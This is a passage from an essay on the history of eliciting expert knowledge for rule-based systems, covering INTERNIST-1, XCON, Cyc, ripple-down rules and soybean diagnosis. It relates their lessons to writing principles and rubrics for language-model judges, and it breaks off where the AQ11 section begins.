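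INTERNIST-1's most common error, which it made six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver disease, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. But low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so it needed a separate explanation. The disease profile listed predisposing factors and effects together without distinguishing them, much as MYCIN's rules had done with age.

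An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, and the team came to realise that most clinicians keep some diagnostic ability even when a case is hard. In the mid-1980s Miller and Myers reused the profiles in a personal computer program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). A physician could use it to look up which diseases fitted a few puzzling findings, or to check a diagnosis they already had in mind.

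*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner et al., 1994) compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarised 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71%, and no program did best on every measure. On average, the programs suggested less than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, and only 19 to 37% of a program's suggestions were relevant. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. Profiles written by other people can evidently fill gaps in an expert's thinking, provided that the expert can ignore the bad suggestions.

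### Would other experts have written the same profiles?

These tests did not measure how much the profiles depended on who wrote them. In *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction*, Giuse and colleagues (1993) gave seven internists the same 109 articles on acute perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. Each internist independently listed the findings and estimated the two numbers for each one. All seven chose the same finding 78.6 times more often than chance would predict. The figure was 9.8 for agreement among exactly six and 1.6 for agreement among five.

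This is good evidence that trained physicians can extract similar findings from the same papers. But the ratios compare their choices with random selection, which specialists who have just read about the disease should easily beat. They were also most likely to agree on the findings that most patients have. The physicians' agreement with the majority was related to their choice of supporting articles, so they might well have agreed less if each had searched the literature alone. And if the papers were wrong or described unusual patients, all seven could have reproduced the same error.

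Agreement was much lower in *Automated Medical Knowledge Acquisition* (Murphy and Friedman, 1994), which used a program that put few constraints on the answers. Ten internists listed possible diagnoses for a patient with chest pain and the findings that would distinguish between them. On average, only 3.3 of the ten listed any given diagnosis, and 2.0 any given finding. Some of the disagreement may have been over wording, because the physicians had no shared vocabulary. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot show whether Giuse's physicians agreed because of the common articles, the instructions or the standard format.

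The choice of expert therefore matters more when experts share less of a basis for their judgements. This should worry developers who ask physicians to write rubrics and those who use preference data, which reflect the tastes of whoever compared the answers.

### Different questions, different knowledge

Even the same expert can give different knowledge to interviewers who use different methods. In card sorting, the expert groups cards labelled with, for example, diseases, and explains what each group has in common. In a think-aloud protocol, the expert talks while working through a case. Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991) report in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems* that card sorting mainly brings out facts and categories, while thinking aloud mainly brings out procedures. Somebody who used only card sorting with Myers might have learned which liver diseases resemble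 each other, but not which test he would order first.

Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues compared such techniques in the late 1980s. Nwana and colleagues cite the group's 1987 work for the finding that how well a technique works varies considerably with the type of knowledge sought, the task and the expert's psychological make-up. If so, an engineer who uses just one technique will probably miss something, and may not notice, because a set of rules about categories can look complete to somebody who never asked about procedures.

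The same problem could affect generated principles. A model asked for criteria will produce criteria, even if the expert's skill lies in the order in which they check things.

### The engineer's own assumptions

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she reports that they used the word "work" very selectively and systematically left out parts of their own work when they described it. She argues that they were just as selective when they studied experts. An engineer who does not count corridor chats as work is unlikely to ask a physician about them, although the physician may settle difficult cases that way. Forsythe thinks such omissions help explain why expert systems are brittle, or "fall off the knowledge cliff", as the builders put it.

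The builders saw the cliff as a purely technical problem. INTERNIST-1 offers some support for both views. Several of its errors in 1982 arose because it could not represent time or anatomy. Myers and Pople knew that these mattered, so this looks like a technical limit and not an oversight. But Pople's first program failed partly because it was based on the assumption that Myers used whatever he explained.

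In a survey that Nwana and colleagues cite, British developers did not consider it a problem to get knowledge out of the expert. They found it harder to make sense of the material, organise it and represent it in a program. But an engineer makes many choices while organising the material, and the expert may never see them, so the engineer could still have the influence that Forsythe describes. Fieldwork can show how an engineer's habits get into a system, but not how many of the system's failures they caused.

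### Two people and a recorder

*BC Protocol* (Bo Zou and Chao Xu, May 2026) revives the interview between expert and engineer to produce examples of reasoning for training language models. It puts more weight on choosing the right two people than on any script. The engineer should know the field well enough to follow the expert, but not so well as to share all the expert's unspoken assumptions. They talk as equals about one of the expert's decisions. The engineer listens for skipped steps and sometimes changes a condition that the expert has taken for granted. With a detective story, the engineer might ask whether a twist would still work if readers already distrusted the narrator. The engineer also decides when to stop, because an expert would probably stop as soon as the answer felt obvious.

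Zou and Xu tested the method on themselves, with Zou as the engineer and Xu as the expert on fiction. They produced 20 samples of reasoning from about three hours of conversation, and Xu wrote another 20 alone on the same topics. Three judge models scored every sample from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without being told which method had produced it. The samples from conversation averaged 4.80 for naturalness of reasoning, against 1.30 for the written samples. The written samples scored higher for information density, 4.07 to 3.02. *BC Protocol* reports no significant difference on the other three criteria.

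The naturalness result is less impressive than it looks. The criterion rewards hesitation, trial and error and self-correction, which are common in speech but which people usually delete when they write. Zou and Xu also deliberately kept these features when they edited the transcripts. A recording of Xu alone, thinking aloud, might have scored just as well, but they did not include one.

The criterion most relevant to tacit knowledge is whether a sample states premises that experts usually take for granted. The conversations scored 2.85 on this criterion and the written samples scored 2.88. Zou and Xu suggest that the judge models may have given credit for technical terms that compress several steps of reasoning. If so, the experiment did not properly measure what the method is supposed to improve.

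They also did not train a model on the samples, so the scores do not show that the conversations would teach a model better judgement. The scores also do not show that Xu originally reached each decision through the reasoning in the transcripts. Clancey's physicians sometimes gave explanations that they had clearly not been using, and a persistent questioner could elicit more of these. Zou and Xu warn that an expert who is questioned for too long starts to rationalise.

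The experiment had only one pair, so it also cannot separate the effects of Xu's expertise, Zou's questions and the conversational format. Separating them would take several experts, each recorded alone and with several engineers.

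## XCON and Cyc: the cost of keeping rules complete and current

MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, and the INTERNIST-1 team judged their program too unreliable for clinical use. XCON, however, which worked out how to assemble computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, went into regular use in January 1980, and the company came to depend on it. XCON's history shows what happens to a rule base once people rely on it.

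Digital let customers pick individual components instead of choosing among a few standard systems, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, out of about 420 that Digital supported for that machine. Somebody had to check that nothing essential was missing, then decide which cabinet and slot each part went into and which cables would connect the parts. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed each time.

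In December 1978 John McDermott and a colleague from Carnegie-Mellon University proposed a rule-based program instead. The manager responsible wanted to believe them but would not pay for the program, so they offered to build a prototype first. McDermott called the program R1, and Digital called it XCON.

### The exceptions nobody mentioned

The prototype took about three person-months. It had some 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly, but it made mistakes on complex ones. From the number and kind of those mistakes, McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, recalls guessing that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September 1979 it had about 750 rules, so the special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. (Rules are a crude unit. Some of R1's did general jobs like printing the output, and if these are left out the growth looks smaller,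 from under 200 rules to 480.)

The experts left out conditions without realizing it. McDermott's technical report *R1* (1980) says they could easily describe the subtasks and the order in which to do them. Within a subtask, their advice had the form "do this, unless that". McDermott would get them to name an action, then push for the exceptions, and they typically assured him that he had everything. When the program ran, he writes, "experts would look at the output, look at me strangely," and ask how R1 could have done such a thing. The missing conditions were mostly not obscure, and they usually seemed obvious once somebody explained them.

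McDermott's explanation is that configurers store their knowledge in a way that makes it very hard to get from an action to its conditions. They recognise a bad configuration when they see one, but they can't list all the ways a good step might go wrong. In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge, because the experts could state it once something reminded them of it.

Two of R1's rules for power supplies show how engineers could add exceptions. The ordinary rule applied when a module in a cabinet needed a power supply, there was space for one, and one was available. R1 then put the power supply in that space. The special rule had the same conditions, except that the module had to be a particular kind of adaptor and a certain voltage regulator also had to be available. R1 then installed both the power supply and the regulator. When both rules applied, R1 used the special rule because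 the language it was written in gave priority to the more specific rule. An engineer could therefore add an exception without changing the ordinary rule.

Correcting a mistake was therefore quite easy. McDermott found the rule responsible, asked the expert what the right action was and what would have indicated it, then copied the rule and added the missing condition. Early on, each conversation produced several rules, because the mistake reminded the expert of related constraints. A later method, ripple-down rules, is built entirely on such corrections.

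McDermott wrote two subtasks as fixed procedures in ordinary code instead of rules, because the experts "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had told him everything relevant. He and his colleagues later had to replace the procedures with about 25 rules.

A language model that writes principles from scratch is in the same position as these experts before the prototype ran. It can list possible exceptions much faster than a configurer can, and its training data may include the manuals. But its assurance that the list is complete is no more reliable than the experts' assurances were. Spangher and colleagues use a loop that gives the model the examples its criteria got wrong, which is closer to what worked at Digital.

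### A good test and a bad eight months

In October and November 1979 Digital tested whether R1 could replace its human configurers. Six experts checked its output for the 50 most recent orders, in groups of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. After each group, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the program and reran the faulty orders with the next group. The experts found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human configurers normally worked out. By the end R1 had configured all 50 orders correctly, and the experts were extremely impressed.

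People at Digital then expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. Early results seemed to support this expectation. In April 1980 McDermott reported that experts had examined R1's output for over 300 further orders and found all but nine acceptable.

The next figures were much worse. Digital introduced a form on which staff at its assembly plants could report a configuration they believed to be wrong, and from May to December 1980 they filled one in for about 40% of orders. An engineer investigated each report, and according to McDermott the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes:

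- an incorrect description of a component in R1's database
- an incorrect rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order as somebody had entered it
- confusion on the part of the person reporting, with nothing actually wrong

Each class therefore accounts for roughly 8% of orders, and incorrect and missing rules together for about 16%. R1's knowledge also included the component descriptions, so a stricter count of knowledge failures would be about 24%. R1 did not cause the errors in the other two classes, though they could still leave a plant with a wrong diagram.

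McDermott attributes the gap to R1 having seen only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the end of the test. When he traced 20 sample orders, R1 used about a third of its rules on every order, another third on none, and the rest on some. Many of the rules were for circumstances that seldom arise, and presumably many of the missing ones were too, which helps explain why seeing so few orders mattered so much.

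Suppose R1 lacked 100 rules, each needed for only one order in 500. About 18% of orders would go wrong. A test on 50 orders would reveal nine or ten of the missing rules. Once McDermott added them, the failure rate would drop to about 16.5%. This invented example shows how a team can fix every mistake it finds and reach a perfect score on its test orders, yet hardly improve the program's record on new ones.

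R1's twelve mistakes in 50 test orders were a warning. If each fell on a different order, R1 failed on 24% of its first attempts, which is in line with what the plants later reported. Digital was reassured by how easily McDermott could fix the mistakes, but that didn't show how many were left. The best guide would have been R1's first attempts at the last group of orders, after four rounds of corrections, although ten orders are too few to give a reliable rate.

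The nine failures in 300 orders are harder to reconcile with the later reports, and McDermott does not explain the difference. In between, his group had rewritten the program, the average order had grown more complex, and Digital had extended R1 to all its American plants and to a second VAX model. The form probably mattered as well. Earlier, one supervisor at one plant had checked the diagrams and passed rule problems to McDermott on his monthly visits. People report more when they have a form for it, and a configuration that is acceptable overall can still have a fault to report.

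About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and one of the main reasons for building R1 was to add whatever was missing. In July 1980 a manager complained that this made R1 less useful. When his plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered did not help. The complaint shocked McDermott. The six experts could not have caught the problem because they were judging whether the configurations were correct, not whether a plant could build from them. People who check a model's rubric for accuracy could miss the same kind of problem.

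### From 250 rules to 6,200

| Date | Rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Exceptions supplied by experts |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | New tasks and corrections |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 | More computer models and options |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Further growth |

The drop in 1980 came from rewriting R1 in a new version of its programming language. A straight translation would have taken a few weeks, but McDermott and three colleagues spent four person-months because they also cleaned up the rules. After a year of additions, some rules repeated each other, some groups could be replaced by a single general rule, and some did simple things in complicated ways. Fixing these problems removed about 150 rules. Another 100, which tested whether a subtask was finished, turned out to be unnecessary,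 and the new language made 50 more redundant. The group added about 50, half of them for new abilities.

McDermott was surprised that the rewrite took so long and that the new program was so much smaller. He concluded that in a field like this people have to build a program piece by piece, because experts reveal what they know that way, but that the program becomes hard for a human maintainer to follow. He expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite.

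Between June and December 1980, R1 gained 350 rules. About 100 of them supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave R1 new things to do. It could now configure an incomplete order both with and without the missing parts, follow special instructions from customers who were buying many similar systems, and plan where the cabinets would stand in a room. So R1 grew mostly because it was useful and people at Digital kept finding more work for it.

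Polit's *R1 And Beyond* reports that Digital's maintainers, mostly engineers without a background in AI, needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could look after R1 themselves. Polit, who worked at Digital, thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. The company eventually set up a training programme for maintainers, with fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

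*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. These changes came largely from outside the program. Wright (1993) cites an estimate by Digital that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge in R1 changed each year. Better interviews would not have helped, because a rule about a disk drive could be correct when the expert stated it and wrong a year later.

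XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming steadily harder to change. In 1980 McDermott had found that corrections seldom had side effects, and that these usually stayed within one subtask, which averaged about eight rules. But XCON applied more specific rules first, so what a rule did depended partly on which others were present. An engineer could also add a condition to a rule just to make it apply before another one. Someone reading the rule later could not tell whether the condition was a fact about computers or a way of controlling the order of work. MYCIN's rule about alcoholics over 17 had the same fault.

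Digital's remedy was a new rule language, RIME (short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). RIME required engineers to give each rule a definite role in solving a problem, such as proposing a step, ruling one out, choosing between those that remained or carrying out the choice. Maintainers could then see what a rule was for and where a new one belonged. This resembles Clancey's separation of strategy from medical facts in NEOMYCIN. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still writing XCON's successor in it, so they could not yet say how much labour it would save over several years. Digital would also still have had to update the rules whenever it changed its products, however well they were organised.

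Despite these problems, XCON was not a failure. *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a late-1980s article in Time, reports that XCON configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year. That figure may be too high, since the article doesn't explain how it was calculated or whether it allows for maintenance costs. But Digital kept paying people to update the rules and invested in a successor, which companies seldom do for a program that loses money.

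In 1981, McDermott worried that Digital was not ready for a program that would always make some mistakes. He wrote that people expect a finished program to have no bugs, but that experts are never finished as long as they live.

### Cheaper edits, same news

A language model could redraft 3,100 rules in an afternoon, and could probably merge the duplicates that took McDermott's group months to clear up. But Digital would still have needed another way to learn that a cabinet had changed. When Digital compiled the original component database, the facts were scattered, and many were not in machine-readable form. Collecting eight to ten facts about each of 420 components took about three person-months, as long as writing the prototype. A model that writes principles from its training data has the same problem, because it may accurately reproduce a treatment guideline or tax rule that has since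 changed. Someone has to know that a new version exists and supply it.

How much upkeep principles need depends on what they are about. "Prefer the answer that admits uncertainty" will last for years, and a constitution of such principles should need far less upkeep than XCON did. A rubric for a medical question may name particular drugs and doses, and could go out of date as quickly as a parts list. A developer with thousands of such rubrics would need a way to find the ones affected by each change in medical practice.

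Corrections may also be harder to make than they were in R1, where an expert who disliked a configuration could usually trace the error to one rule. A judge model reads all its principles together, and it is often unclear which one, if any, led to a bad score. Adding a sentence to prevent that score may change how the model interprets the other principles. Developers therefore have to rerun the old cases after every edit, as MYCIN's builders did, and they will do this more often because the text of a principle is easy to change.

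### Cyc

Digital dealt with each gap by adding another rule. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that many of the gaps in expert systems arose because the programs had no common sense to fall back on. One of his examples was a car loan program that approves a teenager who claims to have held the same job for twenty years. A loan officer doesn't need a rule to catch this, because everyone knows that people don't start work before they are born.

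In 1984, at a Texas research consortium called MCC, Lenat began Cyc, a project to write this knowledge down once, in formal logic, so that any program could use it. The title of a 1986 paper by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd named two problems that common sense was meant to overcome, "brittleness and knowledge acquisition bottlenecks". Common sense would make a program less brittle by giving it something to reason from when its specialist rules didn't cover a case. The bottleneck would take longer to overcome, because Lenat planned on roughly a decade of entering knowledge by hand before Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading.

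The Cyc team soon found that they could not keep everything in one consistent collection. For example, a program needs to know that vampires don't exist to answer questions about the world, and that Dracula is a vampire to answer questions about novels. The team therefore divided the knowledge into contexts called microtheories, each of which only had to be consistent within itself. This made the collection easier to extend, but somebody had to decide which contexts a question belonged to.

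By 1995, according to Lenat, a "person-century" of effort had produced about a million hand-written axioms. Myers had refused to put that much work into a successor to INTERNIST-1. Yuxi Liu's critical history of Cyc, published as an obituary for the project in 2025, puts the total after forty years at about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc did find paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to turn medical researchers' questions into database searches for suitable patients. But learning by reading never took over from writing rules by hand on the scale Lenat had planned, and Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach "intellectual maturity".

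Cyc's performance is hard to judge because most of the system remained the private property of Lenat's company, Cycorp. In a 2015 review of common-sense reasoning, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. But in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Marcus and Lenat argued that language models should work with a system like Cyc, which can show each step of its reasoning. Cyc would check what the model wrote, and the model would suggest new knowledge for Cyc. This is a reasonable way to reduce the work of writing axioms by hand, but somebody would still have to check the suggestions, because a false axiom in Cyc could affect every conclusion that depended on it.

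Language models have learned a lot of common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it down as axioms. A judge model would very probably flag the teenager's twenty years of employment even if its principles mentioned only income and debts. This is the best reason to expect generated principles to be less brittle than XCON's rules, since the model applying them already has much of the background knowledge Lenat wanted to supply. But a Cycorp engineer could look up and correct what Cyc contained about jobs and ages, whereas a developer has to test a judge model on cases to find out what it assumes.

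Some researchers still want common knowledge in a form that people can check. *A Community-Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, proposes a general-purpose resource that is openly available and verifiable, which Cyc for the most part was not. One of the paper's more promising ideas is an open framework in which different groups contribute modules of knowledge and people try them out in practical applications, with agreed conventions and social structures for the contributors. The social structures may be harder to build than the software. Even for R1, which did a single job at a single company and had fewer than a thousand rules at the time, Digital planned a maintenance group of twelve.

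## Ripple-down rules: experts correcting one case at a time

XCON's rules went out of date largely because Digital kept changing its products. GARVAN-ES1, a program that interpreted thyroid tests, also needed constant revision, even though the thyroid gland stays the same from year to year. Researchers at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney built it to help general practitioners interpret test results by adding comments to laboratory reports. It was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, according to a 1986 review cited in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009). Its builders maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989, and reported that there was always one more important change to make (cited in *Knowledge maintenance*, Menzies, 1999).

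### A rule with thirty tests

The thyroid releases two hormones, T4 (thyroxine) and T3, and the pituitary gland releases TSH to stimulate the thyroid. In thyrotoxicosis, usually the result of an overactive thyroid, T4 and T3 are high and TSH is typically very low. But T4 can also be high because the patient takes thyroxine tablets, or because pregnancy has increased the protein that carries T4 in the blood.

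*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a rule file that appears to be a late version of GARVAN-ES1, shows how these complications affected the rules. Under one short rule, a certain pattern of hormone levels produces a comment suggesting toxicosis, unless the patient is pregnant or taking an antithyroid drug. An expert could have dictated that rule in one sentence. Rule 22310, which also leads to a comment about thyrotoxicosis, combines 30 tests with nested ands and ors. It can be satisfied in two ways. A note that the patient is hyperthyroid rules out the first, but one branch of the second requires a note of hyperthyroidism or antithyroid treatment. Presumably a patient once prompted each of these conditions, but the file doesn't record which patient or why.

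The people who maintained the file evidently had trouble following it. Five rules carry the remark "possibly wrong see ken". Another has a condition that can never be true, because it requires the same test to be both missing and normal. Judging by the neighbouring rules, somebody typed the wrong test name. The mistake did no harm, because the preceding rule covers the same patients.

### "Because it croaks"

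Compton and Jansen traced the problems of maintaining GARVAN-ES1 to a misunderstanding about what experts say. In their view, experts asked about a decision justify it and never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the context in which they are asked. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but problems arise when an engineer records it without the context, as a general rule.

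Richards explains the method with an example that also illustrates the argument. If the only other animal under discussion is a leopard, "because it croaks" is a good reason for calling something a frog. It is no longer a good reason once a toad is included, because toads croak too. An engineer who had turned the expert's reason into the general rule "if it croaks, it is a frog" would have made a mistake, even though the expert's reason was right for the original comparison.

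"Never" is a strong claim to base on experience with one program, and an expert who calculates a drug dose can surely report the calculation. But the argument fits Clancey's physicians, who gave explanations they had clearly not been using, and McDermott's configurers, who remembered exceptions only when they saw a mistake. The remedy also works under the weaker claim that a justification is reliable at least in its own context, because a program can store that context with the justification.

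### Adding an exception

Compton and Jansen's proposed method, ripple-down rules, replaces the interview with corrections. The program starts with few rules or none, and an expert reads the comments it produces. When a comment is wrong, the expert enters the right one and picks a feature that distinguishes this patient from the patient whose case is stored with the faulty rule. The program then attaches a new rule to the faulty one as an exception, and stores the new patient's case with it. These stored cases are called cornerstone cases. In the purest version of the method, nobody edits or deletes old rules.

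Here is an invented example, with comments like those in the thyroid file:

| Rule | Exception to | Condition | Comment | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | Always applies | None | None |
| 1 | Rule 0 | T4 is high | Thyrotoxicosis | Patient A: high T4, undetectable TSH |
| 2 | Rule 1 | Takes thyroxine | Dose too high | Patient B: high T4, undetectable TSH, takes thyroxine |
| 3 | Rule 1 | Pregnant | Increased binding protein | Patient C: high T4, normal TSH, pregnant |
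| 4 | Rule 3 | TSH is undetectable | Thyrotoxicosis | Patient D: high T4, undetectable TSH, pregnant |

To interpret a report, the program starts at rule 0 and tests its exceptions in the order the expert added them. As soon as one applies, the program moves to that rule's own exceptions. The last rule that applied supplies the comment.

Patient B arrives when only rules 0 and 1 exist, so the program wrongly suggests thyrotoxicosis. Unlike A, B takes thyroxine, so the pathologist makes that the condition for rule 2. Patient C also gets the wrong comment from rule 1. She differs from A in two ways, her pregnancy and her normal TSH, and the pathologist picks pregnancy as the condition for rule 3. That condition proves too broad when patient D arrives, pregnant but with an undetectable TSH, and the pathologist adds rule 4 to correct it. A and B keep their comments throughout. A is neither pregnant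 nor taking thyroxine, and the program never checks rule 3 for B because rule 2 applies first.

If an engineer had kept editing rule 1 instead, it would have grown from "T4 is high" to "T4 is high, the patient does not take thyroxine, and either she is not pregnant or her TSH is undetectable". Rule 22310 looks like the product of many such edits. The tree contains the same knowledge, but a reader can see which patient prompted each condition. That makes the tree close to the library of cases Clancey later proposed.

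However, old cases are protected only if they are cornerstone cases, meaning they once required a change to the rules. Suppose a patient just like D had come in before C. Rule 1 would have given her the right comment, so nobody would have stored her case. Rule 3 would then have changed her comment to a wrong one, and no check would have caught it.

### PEIRS

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, says PEIRS started with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000. A registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) built them without a knowledge engineer. More than 950 were in place after nine months of operation. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each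 day, and a pathologist checked these before they went out.

Menzies, citing a 1993 paper by the PEIRS team, reports that PEIRS's conclusions were 99% accurate in the roughly one-fifth of human biochemistry it covered, and that maintaining it took a few minutes a day. At 100 comments a day, 99% accuracy would mean about one wrong comment daily, which fits a few minutes' work. If the accuracy figure comes from these routine checks, the test was less demanding than MYCIN's evaluation, because a pathologist may accept a plausible comment that they hadn't thought of themselves. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to it.

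Some of its builders had by then helped found a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree. *Industrial Applications* discloses that Compton owns a small share of it. The company's customers have built over 800 rule bases, the largest with about 16,000 rules. A pathologist typically adds a rule in a minute or two, having already noticed what is odd about the report and needing only to select it on the screen. One rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and ten hours or fewer in each later year, under 100 hours in total.

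PUFF took almost 50 hours of an expert's time for 55 rules. That comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, because PUFF's hours included working out how to describe a patient, while the pathologists' hours leave out the work of the company's staff, who train them, sometimes write a starter set of rules, and connect the program to the laboratory's computers. The falling hours are still impressive, because XCON became harder to change as it grew, whereas these pathologists could add the three-thousandth rule about as easily as the thirtieth.

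Researchers at IBM found another advantage of ripple-down rules when they used them to clean up Indian street addresses. They compared the rules with a commercial tool and two machine learning methods. All four did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better than the others on addresses from the whole country. *Industrial Applications* suggests this is because the people who wrote the rules understood what an address should look like. If so, an expert who picks out a feature adds knowledge that the stored cases lack, which makes the rules less brittle.

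### Repeats, order and unseen errors

Rules 1 and 4 in the example lead to the same comment, so a pathologist who later learns of another exception to thyrotoxicosis may have to enter it under both. This repetition is a common objection to the method. PEIRS was especially prone to it because it could give only one conclusion per case. A later version of the method allows several conclusions per case, each from its own branch of the tree. This removes much of the repetition, but two branches can produce the same wrong comment and need separate corrections. Richards replies that commercial versions copy a correction to the other branches automatically. She also cites studies, some of them simulations, in which experts usually arrived at a precise enough rule after two or three cases.

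The order in which patients arrive also matters. A pregnant woman who takes thyroxine gets the comment about her dose, because rule 2 comes before rule 3. If patient C had arrived before patient B, the same woman would have got the comment about binding protein. Defenders of the method can answer that a bad order adds some extra rules and that the expert will correct any errors it causes. The answer to both objections therefore depends on somebody seeing the errors.

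In PEIRS somebody did, because a pathologist read every comment. Beamtree (2023) reports that in 2011 laboratories released 85.4% of 7.5 million reports without a manual check. Laboratories can set how much checking they want, so this figure reflects how far they trusted the rules, not how often the rules were right. A report that nobody at the laboratory reads can prompt a correction there only if a doctor calls to complain.

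*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes a partial solution, a program that detects when a case is beyond its competence and requests help. Richards describes one version, which records the values that go with each comment and warns the pathologist if a new patient's values fall outside them. It would have flagged patient D, because the only case behind the comment about binding protein had a normal TSH. It would also raise false alarms, and the researchers had to add filters so that, for example, it didn't check whether male patients were ovulating. Because the warning depends on unusual values, a wrong comment on an ordinary-looking report would still get through.

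Menzies adds some limits that better checking would not remove. Ripple-down rules offer no way to settle a disagreement between two experts. They also depend on definitions outside the tree. In *Thyroid Hormone Rules*, for example, TSH counts as high above 6. If the laboratory changed that threshold, every rule that mentions high TSH would change its meaning. Because each correction deals with one case, the rules may never add up to a general strategy. Menzies imagines a student taxi driver who learns many tricks for getting from Sydney to Canberra but never learns to find the shortest route on a map.

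### Corrections to written principles

Spangher and colleagues had a model correct its own criteria in a loop that also keeps the old cases, but ripple-down rules protect their cornerstone cases more strictly. Spangher and colleagues measure how well the criteria predict past decisions overall, so a new criterion can make some correct predictions wrong as long as it corrects a larger number of wrong ones.

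A developer who revises a constitution after each bad answer could adopt the stricter check by keeping every case that led to a change and rejecting any new wording that reverses the verdict on one of them. This would take more computation than in PEIRS, where a new exception could only affect patients whose reports reached the faulty rule. With a judge model, the developer would have to rerun every stored case, probably several times because the model may score the same answer differently on different runs. They should also store some cases that the judge model has always got right, to close the gap that patient D exposed.

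Compton and Jansen's argument also applies to how developers ask a model for a principle. A developer who asks "What makes a good answer to a medical question?" is asking for a rule without a context, as was common in the old interviews. It may work better to show the model a good answer and a bad one that scored equally under its principles, and ask for the difference. Preference data already come in pairs, so developers have plenty of material. The model might pick a difference that just happens to separate these two answers, such as length. The PEIRS registrar could have made the same kind of mistake, but knew what pregnancy does to T4. A model's choice would need testing on further pairs.

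Corrections can be kept separate from the principles. *Paul Compton's home page* describes work from 2023 that put ripple-down rules on top of a machine-learned system for assessing credit risk. The learned system's answer stands unless a rule overrides it, and people write rules for cases it got wrong because it had seen too few examples. A developer could add exceptions to a judge model in the same way, leaving its principles unchanged. Each exception would affect only the cases that meet its conditions, although a language model might have to decide which cases do, and it could get that wrong too.

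## Soybean diagnosis: rules found by machine against rules stated by experts

With ripple-down rules, experts didn't have to state general rules, but they still had to pick the feature that set each new case apart. A program can look for that feature itself if it has enough cases with known answers, as Meta-DENDRAL did with molecules. In a 1980 paper, Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky compared rules that plant pathologists had stated for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases with rules that a program called AQ11 had induced from diagnosed cases.

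They tested both sets of rules on 340 cases that AQ11 had not learned from. The experts' rules put the correct disease first in 71.8% of cases, and AQ11's rules did so in 97.6%. This gap may not be typical, and the experts' limited insight into their own methods is only one possible cause of it, so the result does not settle whether developers should stop asking experts for principles and collect their decisions instead.

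### What the pathologists said

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes both kinds of rule and PLANT/ds, the advisory program that came out of this work. The team of computer scientists and plant pathologists began by choosing descriptors, which are the facts a rule can mention, such as the month, the rainfall or whether leaf spots have yellow halos. They wanted facts that mattered for diagnosis and that a grower could report without a microscope. They separated two possible values of a descriptor only if the difference might change a diagnosis.

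The pathologists then described how they recognised each disease, separating significant conditions from confirmatory ones. Their rule for powdery mildew has three significant conditions: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and there is mildew on the upper leaf surface. The confirmatory conditions are below-normal rainfall and normal or above-normal temperatures. Significant conditions made up 80% of the score and confirmatory ones 20%.

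Suppose a grower finds mildew on the upper surface of abnormal leaves in August, after normal rainfall and temperatures. All the significant conditions hold, so their average is 1. One of the two confirmatory conditions holds, so their average is 0.5. The score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. PLANT/ds suggested the disease with the highest score and listed any others within 0.2 of it as alternatives. With the elicited rules, it ignored diseases that scored below 0.65.

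Some rules were subtler. The one for downy mildew gave full weight to July and August, 0.8 to June and September, 0.7 to October and 0.1 to the rest of the year. It also required mouldy, abnormal seeds, but only in September and October.

### How AQ11 found its rules

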